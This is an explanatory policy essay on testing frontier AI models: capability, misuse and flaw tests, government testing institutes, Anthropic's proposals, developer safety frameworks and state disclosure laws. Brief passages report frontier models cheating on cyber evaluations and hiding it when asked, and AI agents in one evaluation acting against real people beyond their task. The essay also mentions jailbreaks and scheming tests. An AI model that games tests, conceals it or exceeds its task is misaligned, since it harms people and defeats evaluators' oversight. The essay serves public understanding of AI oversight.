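# Testing frontier AI for capabilities, misuse and safety flaws as a near-term policy tool

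## What is being tested, by whom, and where the idea came from

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Testers give a model set tasks, before or after its release, to find out what it can do, how much it would help someone who wants to cause harm, and where it misbehaves. Developers already test their own models this way. In July 2023 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the UN Security Council that governments should also invest in better ways to test them. The dispute since then has been over who should run the tests and how far their results can be trusted.

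### Why a general-purpose model is hard to certify

Governments certify many dangerous products. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, for example, crash-tests cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) contrasts this with the looser arrangements for AI. Crash tests work because everyone agrees what a car is for and engineers know fairly well how collisions injure people.

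A frontier model has no such agreed use. The same model drafts contracts, writes software, tutors schoolchildren and, when connected to the right tools, operates a computer on its own. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) observed in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) that requirements and methods vary significantly between fields, and that testers tailor many parts of an evaluation to one application. A general-purpose model has no single application to tailor to, and people find uses after release that the developer did not foresee. Clark, in *AI Safety and Corporate Power*, the prepared text of the UN speech, compared the situation to "building engines without understanding the science of combustion".

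An AI model's capabilities can change after it has been tested. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of the first year's work at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government testing body, lists events that should prompt a new test. They include new tools such as web search, extra training for a specialised field, and the discovery by outsiders of new ways to get more out of the same model. The last of these can happen without any action by the developer.

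In 2024, AISI described an independent evaluation as a "snapshot" and judged the science "too nascent" for anyone to certify a system as safe. Early in 2026, NIST still wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". A test result on a frontier model is evidence of how the model performs on certain tasks under certain conditions, but it does not certify that the model is safe.

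### Capability, misuse and flaws

A capability test measures what a model can do when it or its user tries to succeed. A misuse test measures how much a model would help someone cause a specified harm. A safety flaw is a failure of the model or its safeguards in which the model does something its developer meant it to refuse, or acts against its instructions.

Suppose a model trained on much of the published science on dangerous pathogens outscores most specialists on a long exam in the field. That is a capability result, but it does not settle whether the model is dangerous, since vaccine researchers want the same knowledge. Whether the model would really help a malicious user is a separate question, because such a user may not know what to ask, may be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one, and may lack practical skills that no text supplies. To measure that help, testers need people,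 or a realistic simulation of them, and a harmless task that resembles the hazardous one, because (as AISI pointed out) attempting the real task would itself be dangerous. Testers have found a safety flaw if the publicly released version answers an openly harmful request that its developer trained it to refuse.

A model can easily pass one kind of test and fail another, so the claim that it "passed safety testing" means little unless one knows which test. A knowledgeable model that reliably refuses harmful requests will get an alarming result on a capability test and a clean one on a test for flaws, and the danger then depends on how long the refusals hold. A weak model that answers everything will do very badly on a refusal test but endanger hardly anyone. A third model might score highly on a knowledge exam but help novices with the practical task no more than a search engine would.

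Testers often examine different versions of the model. AISI asks developers for a version trained only to be helpful, which shows the underlying capability, and for the version the public will get, which lets testers judge the safeguards. The standard of proof also differs. Testers judge capability by the model's best attempt, so one success in twenty tries is enough to prove that it can do the task. Flaws are judged by the worst attempt, because a persistent user could find the one harmful request in a thousand that the model doesn't refuse. NIST lists among its open questions how evaluators can distinguish best-case or worst-case performance from average reliability.

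Some flaws appear without a malicious user. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models AISI tested for cheating on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that during one of its own evaluations of cyber capabilities, AI agents (models that carry out many steps through software tools) had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and had resumed most of its evaluation work by the start of October, as it explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

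### Terms that recur

Developer assurance is a developer's own statement that its model is safe enough. It may appear in a safety framework (a company's published policy for handling dangerous capabilities), a model report or a promise to government. Critics object to relying on it alone. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), warned against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith".

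A safeguard is a measure that limits harmful use, such as trained refusals, filters on answers or checks on who gets access. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked.

Uplift is the improvement in a person's performance with a model over the same kind of person without it. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 practitioners about studies that measure it. The usual design is a randomised controlled trial: researchers assign volunteers by lot to work with the model or without it, then compare the two groups. If 30 people in 100 completed a task with the model and 20 in 100 without it, the uplift would be 10 percentage points. Much hangs on what the second group may use. AISI compares models with existing tools such as internet search, which is sensible, since a malicious person has those already.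 Official US guidance on all this is very new. NIST issued a first draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on 24 November 2026 and will take comments until 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the US government's new term for AI.)

Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out a model's best performance through better instructions, extra training or supporting software. Too little elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. AISI admitted in 2024 that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to have come close to the best performance a well-motivated user might get from a model.

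A threshold is a test result, fixed in advance, at which a developer or government must act. It is fixed in advance so that nobody can quietly change it after seeing the score. AISI's stated goal is to match each dangerous capability with a set of tests and to define beforehand which results cross the threshold.

Time and money decide which of these tests a given model actually gets. AISI described a pilot scheme with three levels:

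- automated question sets and tasks, which take a few days to run;
- tailored elicitation with some expert probing, which takes one to two weeks;
- full probing by specialists, sometimes with an uplift study, which can take several weeks.

Testers move to the next level when a result is worrying or surprising. They therefore run studies with human participants least readily, though these come closest to the feared harm. AISI said such studies are not practical for every subject of concern. It also left open how well the quick tests predict the results of the slower ones. If a quick test is falsely reassuring, testers will not go on to run the slower one.

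### The testers

The developer is the first to test a model. Its staff know the model, have unrestricted access to it and can test it throughout training, but they work for the company that wants to sell it. Independent testing means testing by a body that did not build the model and does not answer to the company that did.

Government institutes are the most prominent independent testers. AISI is a directorate of the UK's science and technology department. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to NIST, part of the Commerce Department. State bodies can design tests using national-security expertise that a private firm would struggle to match, but they mostly lack legal power. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar organisations in ten other countries, and note that AISI cannot compel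 a company to share a model and depends on developers' goodwill.

Private companies and non-profits also evaluate AI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri name Apollo Research and Faculty AI among the firms that have grown up around AISI, and NIST lists a research agreement between CAISI and the non-profit OpenMined. Universities take part too. In 2024, NIST awarded Carnegie Mellon University $6 million for a joint centre on AI testing and evaluation. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use AISI's free testing software, Inspect, so different groups' evaluations of a model may well rely on the same tools.

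### From the Security Council to the institutes

On 18 July 2023 the United Kingdom, then president of the Security Council, convened the Council's first debate on AI. Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN body, possibly modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Clark, one of two invited experts, made a more modest request for ways to test AI systems for "capabilities, misuses and potential safety flaws", in the words of the United Nations Security Council's record of its *9381st meeting* (2023). Clark told the Council that no standards or even best practices for such tests existed yet, which gave companies an information advantage over governments.

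Clark's prepared text calls testing "the most useful thing we can work on", while the UN record of the speech has "a useful thing that we can do". Clark said the two versions differ by about twenty words, with no real change of substance. But the prepared text makes testing the top priority rather than one useful step among others, and only that stronger claim is controversial.

The UK founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month it hosted an AI summit at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute at that summit and placed it within NIST, with an initial budget of $10 million, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute*.

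Both changed their names in 2025. On 14 February the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* set out the new emphasis on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, with a new team on criminal misuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle insisted that its work would not change, while eWeek, in *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, called the announcement a significant departure from the original mandate. Kyle was closer to the truth about frontier testing. Weapons and cyber-attacks were already on the institute's list in 2024, and a ministerial statement ten days after the renaming, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025),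 still referred to risks "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users.

The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US institute would become CAISI, and complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI kept the testing role, through voluntary agreements with developers and focused on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also became the industry's main point of contact in government and was to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. Carvao (2025) read the new name as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI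 Standards and Innovation*, relayed the opposite view, that the core mission continued under a new name. Both views have some merit, since CAISI kept the testing but also became the industry's advocate abroad.

In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). CAISI was renamed again that autumn and is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though NIST's own page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISI)*, still uses the older acronym in places. The mandate on that page is almost the same as in 2025. ABC News reported in November 2026 that the centre had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research, and received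 $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

AISI has begun to address the gap Clark described in 2023. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it offered to help developers work out good practice that could later inform formal standards, but said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements".

### Four positions

Whether anyone should mandate requirements is one of the points on which four broad positions part.

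- Independent tests first: governments should build the capacity to test frontier models before they attempt larger rules, because without measurements of their own they can only take a company's word.
- Developers' own tests with disclosure: the companies know their models best, so they should do the testing and publish their methods and results for others to check.
- Binding approval: a developer should need a regulator's permission before it releases a sufficiently powerful model, or even before it trains one, since a test that cannot stop anything protects nobody.
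- Protection of society: dangerous capabilities will spread whatever the tests find (the AI Security Institute puts leading open models, which anyone can download, only four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks), so the effort should go into defences that work even when a model gets through.

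## The case for building independent tests first

In the UN speech, Clark treated testing as the foundation any later AI regulation would need. His argument can be set out in the following premises.

1. The capabilities that make a model useful sit beside others that make it dangerous.
2. Developers cannot foresee everything a model will do once people use it.
3. Companies know more about their models than governments do, which gives them the upper hand.
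4. Every rule, strict or light, depends on measuring what models do.
5. It is possible to start building the necessary tests now.

The conclusion is that governments should invest in testing before they attempt more ambitious policy. Clark stated the first four premises but only implied the last, since calling for investment in better tests assumes that the money would produce them.

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed that governments measure AI systems continuously, much as they track inflation or road traffic, and begin with small pilot projects. Officials would examine only what an ordinary customer could buy, so companies would have to do less than they would for tests of frontier models before release, which require far more access.

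### How well the premises hold

Few people dispute that useful and dangerous capabilities go together. Clark's example was a model that helps people understand biology and could also help someone construct a biological weapon. But chemistry textbooks and search engines also have good and bad uses, and governments don't test those before publication. The case for testing a model depends on how much it adds to the danger they already pose, and experts still disagree about this for biology. That is a reason to measure this uplift, since without a measurement there is little evidence for either alarm or reassurance. Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) suggests that a developer could respond to the result by removing the capability from the widely available version, restricting it to customers whose identity the company has checked, and making sure the relevant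 government agencies know.

The premise that models are unpredictable can count against testing as well as for it. *Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on the assumptions behind AI evaluations, observes that developers do not know what their systems can do until they test them, "and sometimes not even then". If the builder cannot foresee a model's behaviour, an outsider with less time and access will probably do no better. Clark conceded in the speech that a deployed system may show subtle problems that nobody noticed in the laboratory. The objection holds against a single test before release, but it is much weaker against what Whittlestone and Clark called monitoring, in which officials repeat the same measurements over time and look for changes. They also thought the broad course of progress was partly predictable, which would let testers prepare for some abilities before they appear.

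AI companies know more about their systems than governments do. In 2021 Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments did nothing about this, surprising deployments would push policymakers into hurried laws, and companies would fund measurement schemes that suited their own commercial interests. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons why making companies publish what they know, though cheaper than building independent tests, would leave much of the information gap open. A developer may misrepresent what it knows, as tobacco companies did for about fifty years. It also cannot disclose flaws it has not found, and it may miss them because it had reasons not to look or because the range of possible behaviour is too large for one company to search.

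Public money for tests would not by itself remove AI companies' advantage. Hatheway (2026) notes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that private owners hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power and that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies building them.

Clark's claim that every rule needs measurement goes too far. A law can protect whistleblowers, punish false statements or require companies to guard their models against theft without anyone testing a model. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, would instead regulate AI according to how it is used. They want a human in charge wherever AI does high-risk work such as medical diagnosis, and warnings to users elsewhere. Their scheme still involves measurement after the fact, because it includes audits of what the high-risk systems produce.

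Any rule that treats more dangerous models differently needs some way to tell how dangerous each one is. Supporters of strict rules accept this. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan to require a regulator's approval for both training and releasing the largest models, lists better evaluation techniques among its three most urgent recommendations.

### Whether a poor test is worse than none

The most serious objection to the premise that tests can be built now is that early tests will be bad and people will believe them. Stanovsky and colleagues tried to show how bad such tests can be. They took 160 dangerous requests from AIRBench, a public benchmark (a standard set of test questions) derived from regulations and company policies, and produced 20 versions of each, changing superficial features such as formatting but keeping the harmful content the same. They gave every version to 11 models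 and had another model grade the 35,200 answers. The safety score varied by at least 5% between versions for most of the models, and by as much as 20% for one. A regulator who happened to use a favourable version could therefore pass a model that would have failed on another. Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that approval based on such benchmarks "will falsely certify unsafe systems".

The models in this experiment were small and well behind the frontier even in 2025, so the figures are weak evidence of how much today's leading models vary. The researchers also found the instability by testing, and a regulator could use 20 versions as easily as they did. The harm comes from treating a passed test as a guarantee.

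Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows how to avoid that mistake by calculating in advance what a clean result could establish. (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults.) Kaur works at a security company's research laboratory, but anyone can check the arithmetic. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to either one test prompt in 100 or one in 200. If it answers 520 prompts without a harmful reply, the odds in favour of the lower rate rise by a factor of about 14. If the possible rates are instead one in 100,000 and one in 200,000, the same result shifts the odds by less than 1%, because a model with either rate would almost certainly have passed. The calculation assumes that the prompts are roughly independent. Small benchmarks are therefore nearly worthless for very rare failures, for which Kaur wants other kinds of evidence, though they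 are adequate for common ones.

This only partly answers the objection, since ministers and customers will mostly hear that a model passed and will not ask about the odds. The problem gets worse once a test has legal force. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Anthropic noted in 2024 that regulations are hard to remove once passed. A poor test does little harm when researchers use it to learn how to build a better one, but it may well be worse than no test if models are legally required to pass it. This favours Clark's approach of building the tests first and making them compulsory later.

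Three years later, the premise looks partly right. Government institutes have built and run tests. But *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's review of OpenAI's proposals for regulation, found that measurement methods, thresholds and assessor institutions were far less developed than the other parts of the proposals, which all depended on them.

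### Anthropic's 2024 proposal

In March 2024 Anthropic proposed a specific scheme for third-party testing. It had already promised, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, to test its models for misuse and accident risks and to release only those that passed. But it called this kind of testing "insufficient" because it depended on the decisions of single private companies. Anthropic argued that testing had to apply to every frontier developer and be trusted by people outside the industry. It expected that the law would eventually require some form of third-party testing before a model could be widely released.

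Anthropic wanted the law to require tests only where companies had poor incentives to govern themselves and where the gain in public safety outweighed the burden. It worried that an easy test might be too inaccurate to achieve anything, and that an accurate one might be so hard to run that it favoured companies with the money to comply. It therefore proposed practice runs before any mandate, and rules that covered only the models needing the most computing power.

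National security came first because some questions about weapons and cyberattacks involve classified knowledge, and only certain governments can test for them properly. Anthropic left most other testing to universities and private firms, and compared the firms to accountants who audit company books.

### The two stages, with numbers

Anthropic proposed testing models in two stages. A fast automated screen would check for a wide range of dangers, and any model it flagged would then get a thorough test, probably led by human experts. The screen should lean towards false alarms, because the second stage can correct them.

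As a made-up example, suppose 200 new models and major updates appear in a year, 10 of them are dangerous, and each expert test takes four weeks. Testing them all by hand would take 800 weeks of work. The table compares two possible screens.

| | Screen that tolerates false alarms | Screen that avoids them |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged, out of 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Harmless models flagged, out of 190 | 38 | 8 |
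| Expert tests needed | 47 | 14 |
| Weeks of expert work | 188 | 56 |
| Dangerous models the experts never see | 1 | 4 |

The tolerant screen sends three more dangerous models to the experts but requires 132 more weeks of their work, or 44 weeks for each additional dangerous model. That is little work if the danger is an epidemic, but a lot if it is a wave of spam. About four in five of the screen's flags are false, so a flag alone does not establish that a model is dangerous. If the experts then recognise eight of the nine dangerous models sent to them and wrongly condemn one harmless model, two dangerous models still get through, one missed by the screen and one by the experts.

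*AI Model Registries* (2024) suggests a different first step: governments would begin with narrow tests for specific known threats, and a model would have to pass them before moving on to more sensitive evaluations. Such tests should be easier to build, but they will miss threats that nobody thought to list. Kaur gives an arithmetical reason for using experts in the second stage. If a team's attack succeeds nine times in ten against an unsafe model and once in ten against a safe one, a single failed attempt is as informative as about 4,400 clean answers on a benchmark for a one-in-a-thousand fault.

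The weak point in Anthropic's version of the design is that companies screen their own systems, so whether experts examine a model at all depends on the developer's own result. Third parties would also audit companies' testing procedures, and the scheme's independence depends heavily on how good those audits are.

### What outsiders need

Anderljung and colleagues set six conditions for effective outside scrutiny. Testers need access to the model, independence from its developer, relevant expertise, and enough time and money. They should examine riskier models more closely. They also need what the paper calls a searching attitude, trying to break the model and discover unknown abilities instead of working through a checklist. Independence requires the developer to give up some control over who does the testing, what they may examine and what happens to their findings.

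The paper warns that without these conditions, outside scrutiny could create "a false sense of security". Enron's auditors missed a fraud partly because they were not independent of its management. Volkswagen designed cars that met emissions standards only while regulators were testing them, and a rushed certification contributed to the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. The paper also recommends at least six months of scrutiny before the release of a frontier model. AISI's most thorough tests can take several weeks.

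### Medicines, cars and aircraft

Advocates of testing regularly point to cars and aircraft as models to copy, which makes Volkswagen and Boeing uncomfortable examples for them. Anthropic pointed to both industries in 2024, along with food and medicine.

The comparison is strongest in showing why a maker should not be the only judge of its product. *Certified Safe* describes Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine that an American company began selling in 1937. The company's laboratory had checked the medicine's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had tested whether it was toxic. It contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The company had tested what mattered for sales, and the people who bore the risk had no say in what was tested.

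The comparison with cars and drugs holds less well on what a test can guarantee. Stanovsky and colleagues note that a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should withstand one at any lower speed, because engineers understand the physics. Testers have no comparable theory for predicting which untried prompts a model will handle safely. Drugs are a closer match, since regulators approve them largely on statistical evidence from trials. But drug trials don't have to account for malicious users searching for an input that makes the product fail. Unlike a drug, whose formula is fixed, a model can also acquire new tools after approval.

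The history of drug regulation also counts against waiting for good tests, because regulators could refuse a drug before the law required clinical trials, and testing improved under that power. *Certified Safe* recounts that Congress responded to the 1937 deaths within a year by requiring makers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The law did not require clinical trials for both safety and effectiveness until 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mainly outside the United States.

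Even now, regulators do not run most of these tests. Hatheway points out that drug companies conduct their own trials under Food and Drug Administration rules. *Certified Safe*, which borrows from aircraft certification, likewise proposes that the developer plan the experiments while the regulator sets the requirements and checks the results. Product safety is therefore a better precedent for legally binding outside rules than for government-run testing.

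### An interested party that changed its mind

Clark and Anthropic are interested parties. Anthropic sells frontier models and would have to pass the tests it recommends, and its competitors would be bound by rules it had helped to shape. Clark told the Security Council that reliable evaluation would help companies earn the trust of the world they want to sell to. In 2024 Anthropic described itself as "not an impartial actor", though only about openly downloadable models. These interests don't make the premises false, and researchers outside the company, including Anderljung and colleagues, reached similar conclusions. Self-interest is more likely to affect the details, such as who pays the testers and how bad a danger must be before anyone can act on it.

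Anthropic's position has also changed, and not always in the same direction. Its *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed laws requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their tests. It called rigid government standards "especially counterproductive" because evaluation methods go out of date within months. This proposal was weaker than the compulsory tests Anthropic had proposed in 2024, although those were to follow a trial period.

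In June 2026 Anthropic went much further when its chief executive, Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency was no longer enough, chiefly because the company's Mythos Preview model had shown that frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity. He defended the earlier caution by pointing to Anthropic's own voluntary rules, arguing that with a fixed list of requirements, items that hardly matter could take up 95% of the compliance effort while some of the biggest risks were missing from the list.

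The accompanying *Advanced AI Framework*, by Anthropic (2026), would require tests for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Large developers would have to engage an independent evaluator within six months of the law passing, and the government would gain some means to block or deter the release of unsafe models. The framework acknowledges that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist".

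The draft bill that followed would let the government block a model only if it might cause at least $1 billion of damage or kill or injure about 50 people, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), which relies on a confidential draft obtained by Politico. A federal judge would decide, and developers could pay their evaluators as long as this did not affect their independence. The report came out the same week that Clark compared unregulated AI companies to a race car on the streets at night without brakes, in remarks reported by Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Co-Founder Renews Call For Robust Regulation of Frontier AI* (2026).

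Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Amodei went further again on 30 November. He called for "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies or organisations they license, with power to block a model's training and its use inside the company as well as its release. He added that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. In 2023 Clark wanted governments to learn to measure AI before they tried anything more ambitious, but Anthropic now wants one law to include both the tests and the power to act on them because it thinks the dangers arrived before the testers were ready.

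## The case for developers' own tests and public disclosure

Before Anthropic asked for compulsory government tests, it argued that developers should test their own models and publish the results. California, New York and Illinois have written much of this position into law. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, develops the position in more detail in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report on when companies should bring in outsiders. The forum holds that outside assessments can add to a company's own safety work but cannot replace it.

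### Why the builder should do the testing

A developer's staff know how they trained a model, what went wrong with earlier versions and which tools customers will connect to it. An outsider with two weeks' access will spend part of that time learning this. The forum concedes that outsiders sometimes know more, especially in highly specialised or classified fields, where a developer may lack both the expertise and the data.

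Developers can also test earlier and more often than an assessor who arrives shortly before launch. A model can be dangerous before its release, because staff already use it and thieves could steal it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that Anthropic tied its tests to both the calendar and increases in computing power, while the South Korean company Naver promised a new evaluation every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold.

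Each outside organisation that tests a model also adds a risk that sensitive material will leak. A full account of how a safeguard fails would help anyone who wants to defeat it, and some tests require a version of the model with fewer safeguards than the public will get. The forum therefore wants assessors to prove that they can protect sensitive information before they receive any, and to receive only as much as they need.

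The last argument is that developers can adapt faster than regulators. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that regulation should begin with compulsory transparency because AI "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track". For example, a company can rewrite a test in an afternoon, while NIST's guidance on measuring uplift is still a draft.

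Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report written with twelve co-authors for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the resulting dilemma for lawmakers. If they act early they may entrench rules that don't work, and if they wait they may leave the public exposed. Disclosure is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later rules. (One of the co-authors now works at Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group is now at OpenAI.)

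These arguments show that developers must test their models, which hardly anyone disputes. They are much weaker as reasons to rely on a developer's word alone. A company that knows its model well may still not be candid about it, and it can keep bad news secret for the same stated reasons as hazardous details. The argument from speed is the best of the four, but it is an argument against detailed rules about how to test, not against letting an outsider check the results.

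### What outsiders would do

The forum gives outside assessors three possible functions, which it calls confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. Assessors can repeat a test to see whether they get the same result, which the forum thinks is most useful when a result is surprising or close to a threshold. They can also review the method without running anything, asking, for example, whether a hacking contest measures the ability to attack real systems or only skill at puzzles, or whether a biology exam tests for dangerous knowledge or only ordinary microbiology. Finally, they can check the reasoning that leads from the results to the claim that the model is safe, looking for mistakes such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

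Outsiders add robustness by bringing their own methods. The forum cites METR, which has developed tests of whether models can carry out AI research by themselves, and Apollo Research, which looks for scheming (a model covertly pursuing aims its developer did not give it). Outsiders also try to break the safeguards. The forum acknowledges that these attempts have exposed a weakness in training models to refuse, which often changes them only superficially and leaves the harmful capability accessible.

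Supplementation is extra help with a developer's own tests, such as when a developer without enough biosecurity specialists hires some to design one. This can improve the test a great deal, but the specialists are not checking the developer's claims.

The forum also lists practical obstacles. Few organisations can do this work to a high standard. Capability tests have no technical standards, so it is hard to compare different assessors' results. To repeat a test exactly, an assessor needs an almost identical version of the model and the original prompts and scoring rules, and even then the model's answers vary from run to run. These obstacles are good reasons to expect a sudden legal requirement to go badly, but weaker reasons for leaving matters as they are, since developers control the access and much of the money that new assessors would need.

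Who decides when to bring in an outside assessor matters more than any of this. Under the forum's approach, the developer chooses when the assessment happens and how deep it goes. A model far below the danger thresholds may need only a limited check, but the company itself measures how far below them the model is. Anthropic's 2024 scheme had the same weakness. The forum even lets a company's own employees do open-ended assessments if they are "sufficiently independent" of the teams running the main tests.

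### Threshold, test, safeguard, decision

Companies organise their testing through safety frameworks, and twelve companies had published one by the end of 2025. The frameworks differ in detail but mostly follow the same four steps.

The company first sets a threshold for each danger it tracks. One of Meta's thresholds is a model that could break into a large company's well-defended network from start to finish without human help. Staff then test whether the model has reached the threshold. If it has, the company must apply safeguards and assess how well they work. Finally, somebody decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue training the model or to release it. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to leadership. A committee of the board can review leadership's decision, and the board can reverse it.

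Stelling and colleagues describe the core of this as an if-then rule. If a model's capability reaches one level, its safeguards must reach another, and if they can't, work stops. Suppose a company sets its threshold at 60% on an exam about dangerous pathogens and requires safeguards that block at least 995 of 1,000 test attacks. A new model scores 63%, and its safeguards block 960 attacks. The company must hold the model back until its safeguards meet the requirement, and anyone who sees the two results can tell whether it complied. If the rule required only "appropriate safeguards", the company could start selling the same model the next day, and nobody could show that it had broken the rule.

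Even exact numbers protect the public only if 995 is the right number. To know that, the company must first decide how much risk it will accept, such as a given chance per year of an attack that kills a given number of people. If it never states that limit, it in effect accepts whatever risk remains after the safeguards it happened to choose.

Some thresholds also depend on competitors. Meta promises to stop development if its safeguards fail, but only where its model would "uniquely enable" the harm. A model no more dangerous than one already on sale might therefore never trigger the promise. Stelling and colleagues point out that if several companies measure risk relative to each other's models, all their standards could weaken together.

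### Disclosure as law

According to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. SB 53, which follows their recommendations, became law that September. The analysis calls SB 53 much narrower than SB 1047 and describes its approach as "very light-touch".

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act, illustrates this approach. The act covers developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and it puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It addresses catastrophic risks, in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass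 destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

A large developer must do the following:

- publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year;
- publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to it;
- publish, when it releases a new model, a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the part outsiders played in them;
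- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular confidential summaries of the risks from its internal use of models;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

The act also protects employees who report serious dangers, and it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years.

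New York's law is nearly the same. The two states require identical frameworks and model reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is slightly stricter, since companies must describe their practices "in detail" and have only 72 hours to report an incident. The more important difference may be that New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to run the law. This office can make rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It could therefore ask for more precise disclosures later without a new act. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

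Illinois went further with SB 315, which passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the main addition as a yearly audit by an independent third party. DLA Piper (2026) also considers the three laws very similar apart from the audit.

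| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Risk summaries with each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

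The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. The auditor must employ or hire people who understand the safety of frontier models. The auditor may read unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act, but the developer can require that this happen on the premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency agency and attorney general also get a redacted copy.

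The auditor must judge whether the company substantially complied with the act, which includes following its own framework, and whether its internal controls are sound. The auditor need not test the models, although press coverage made the audit sound like a test of them. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, for example, described "independent inspections of AI systems". A company that promised a weak test and ran it faithfully should pass. The audit is still a real gain, because someone outside the company will see the redacted material.

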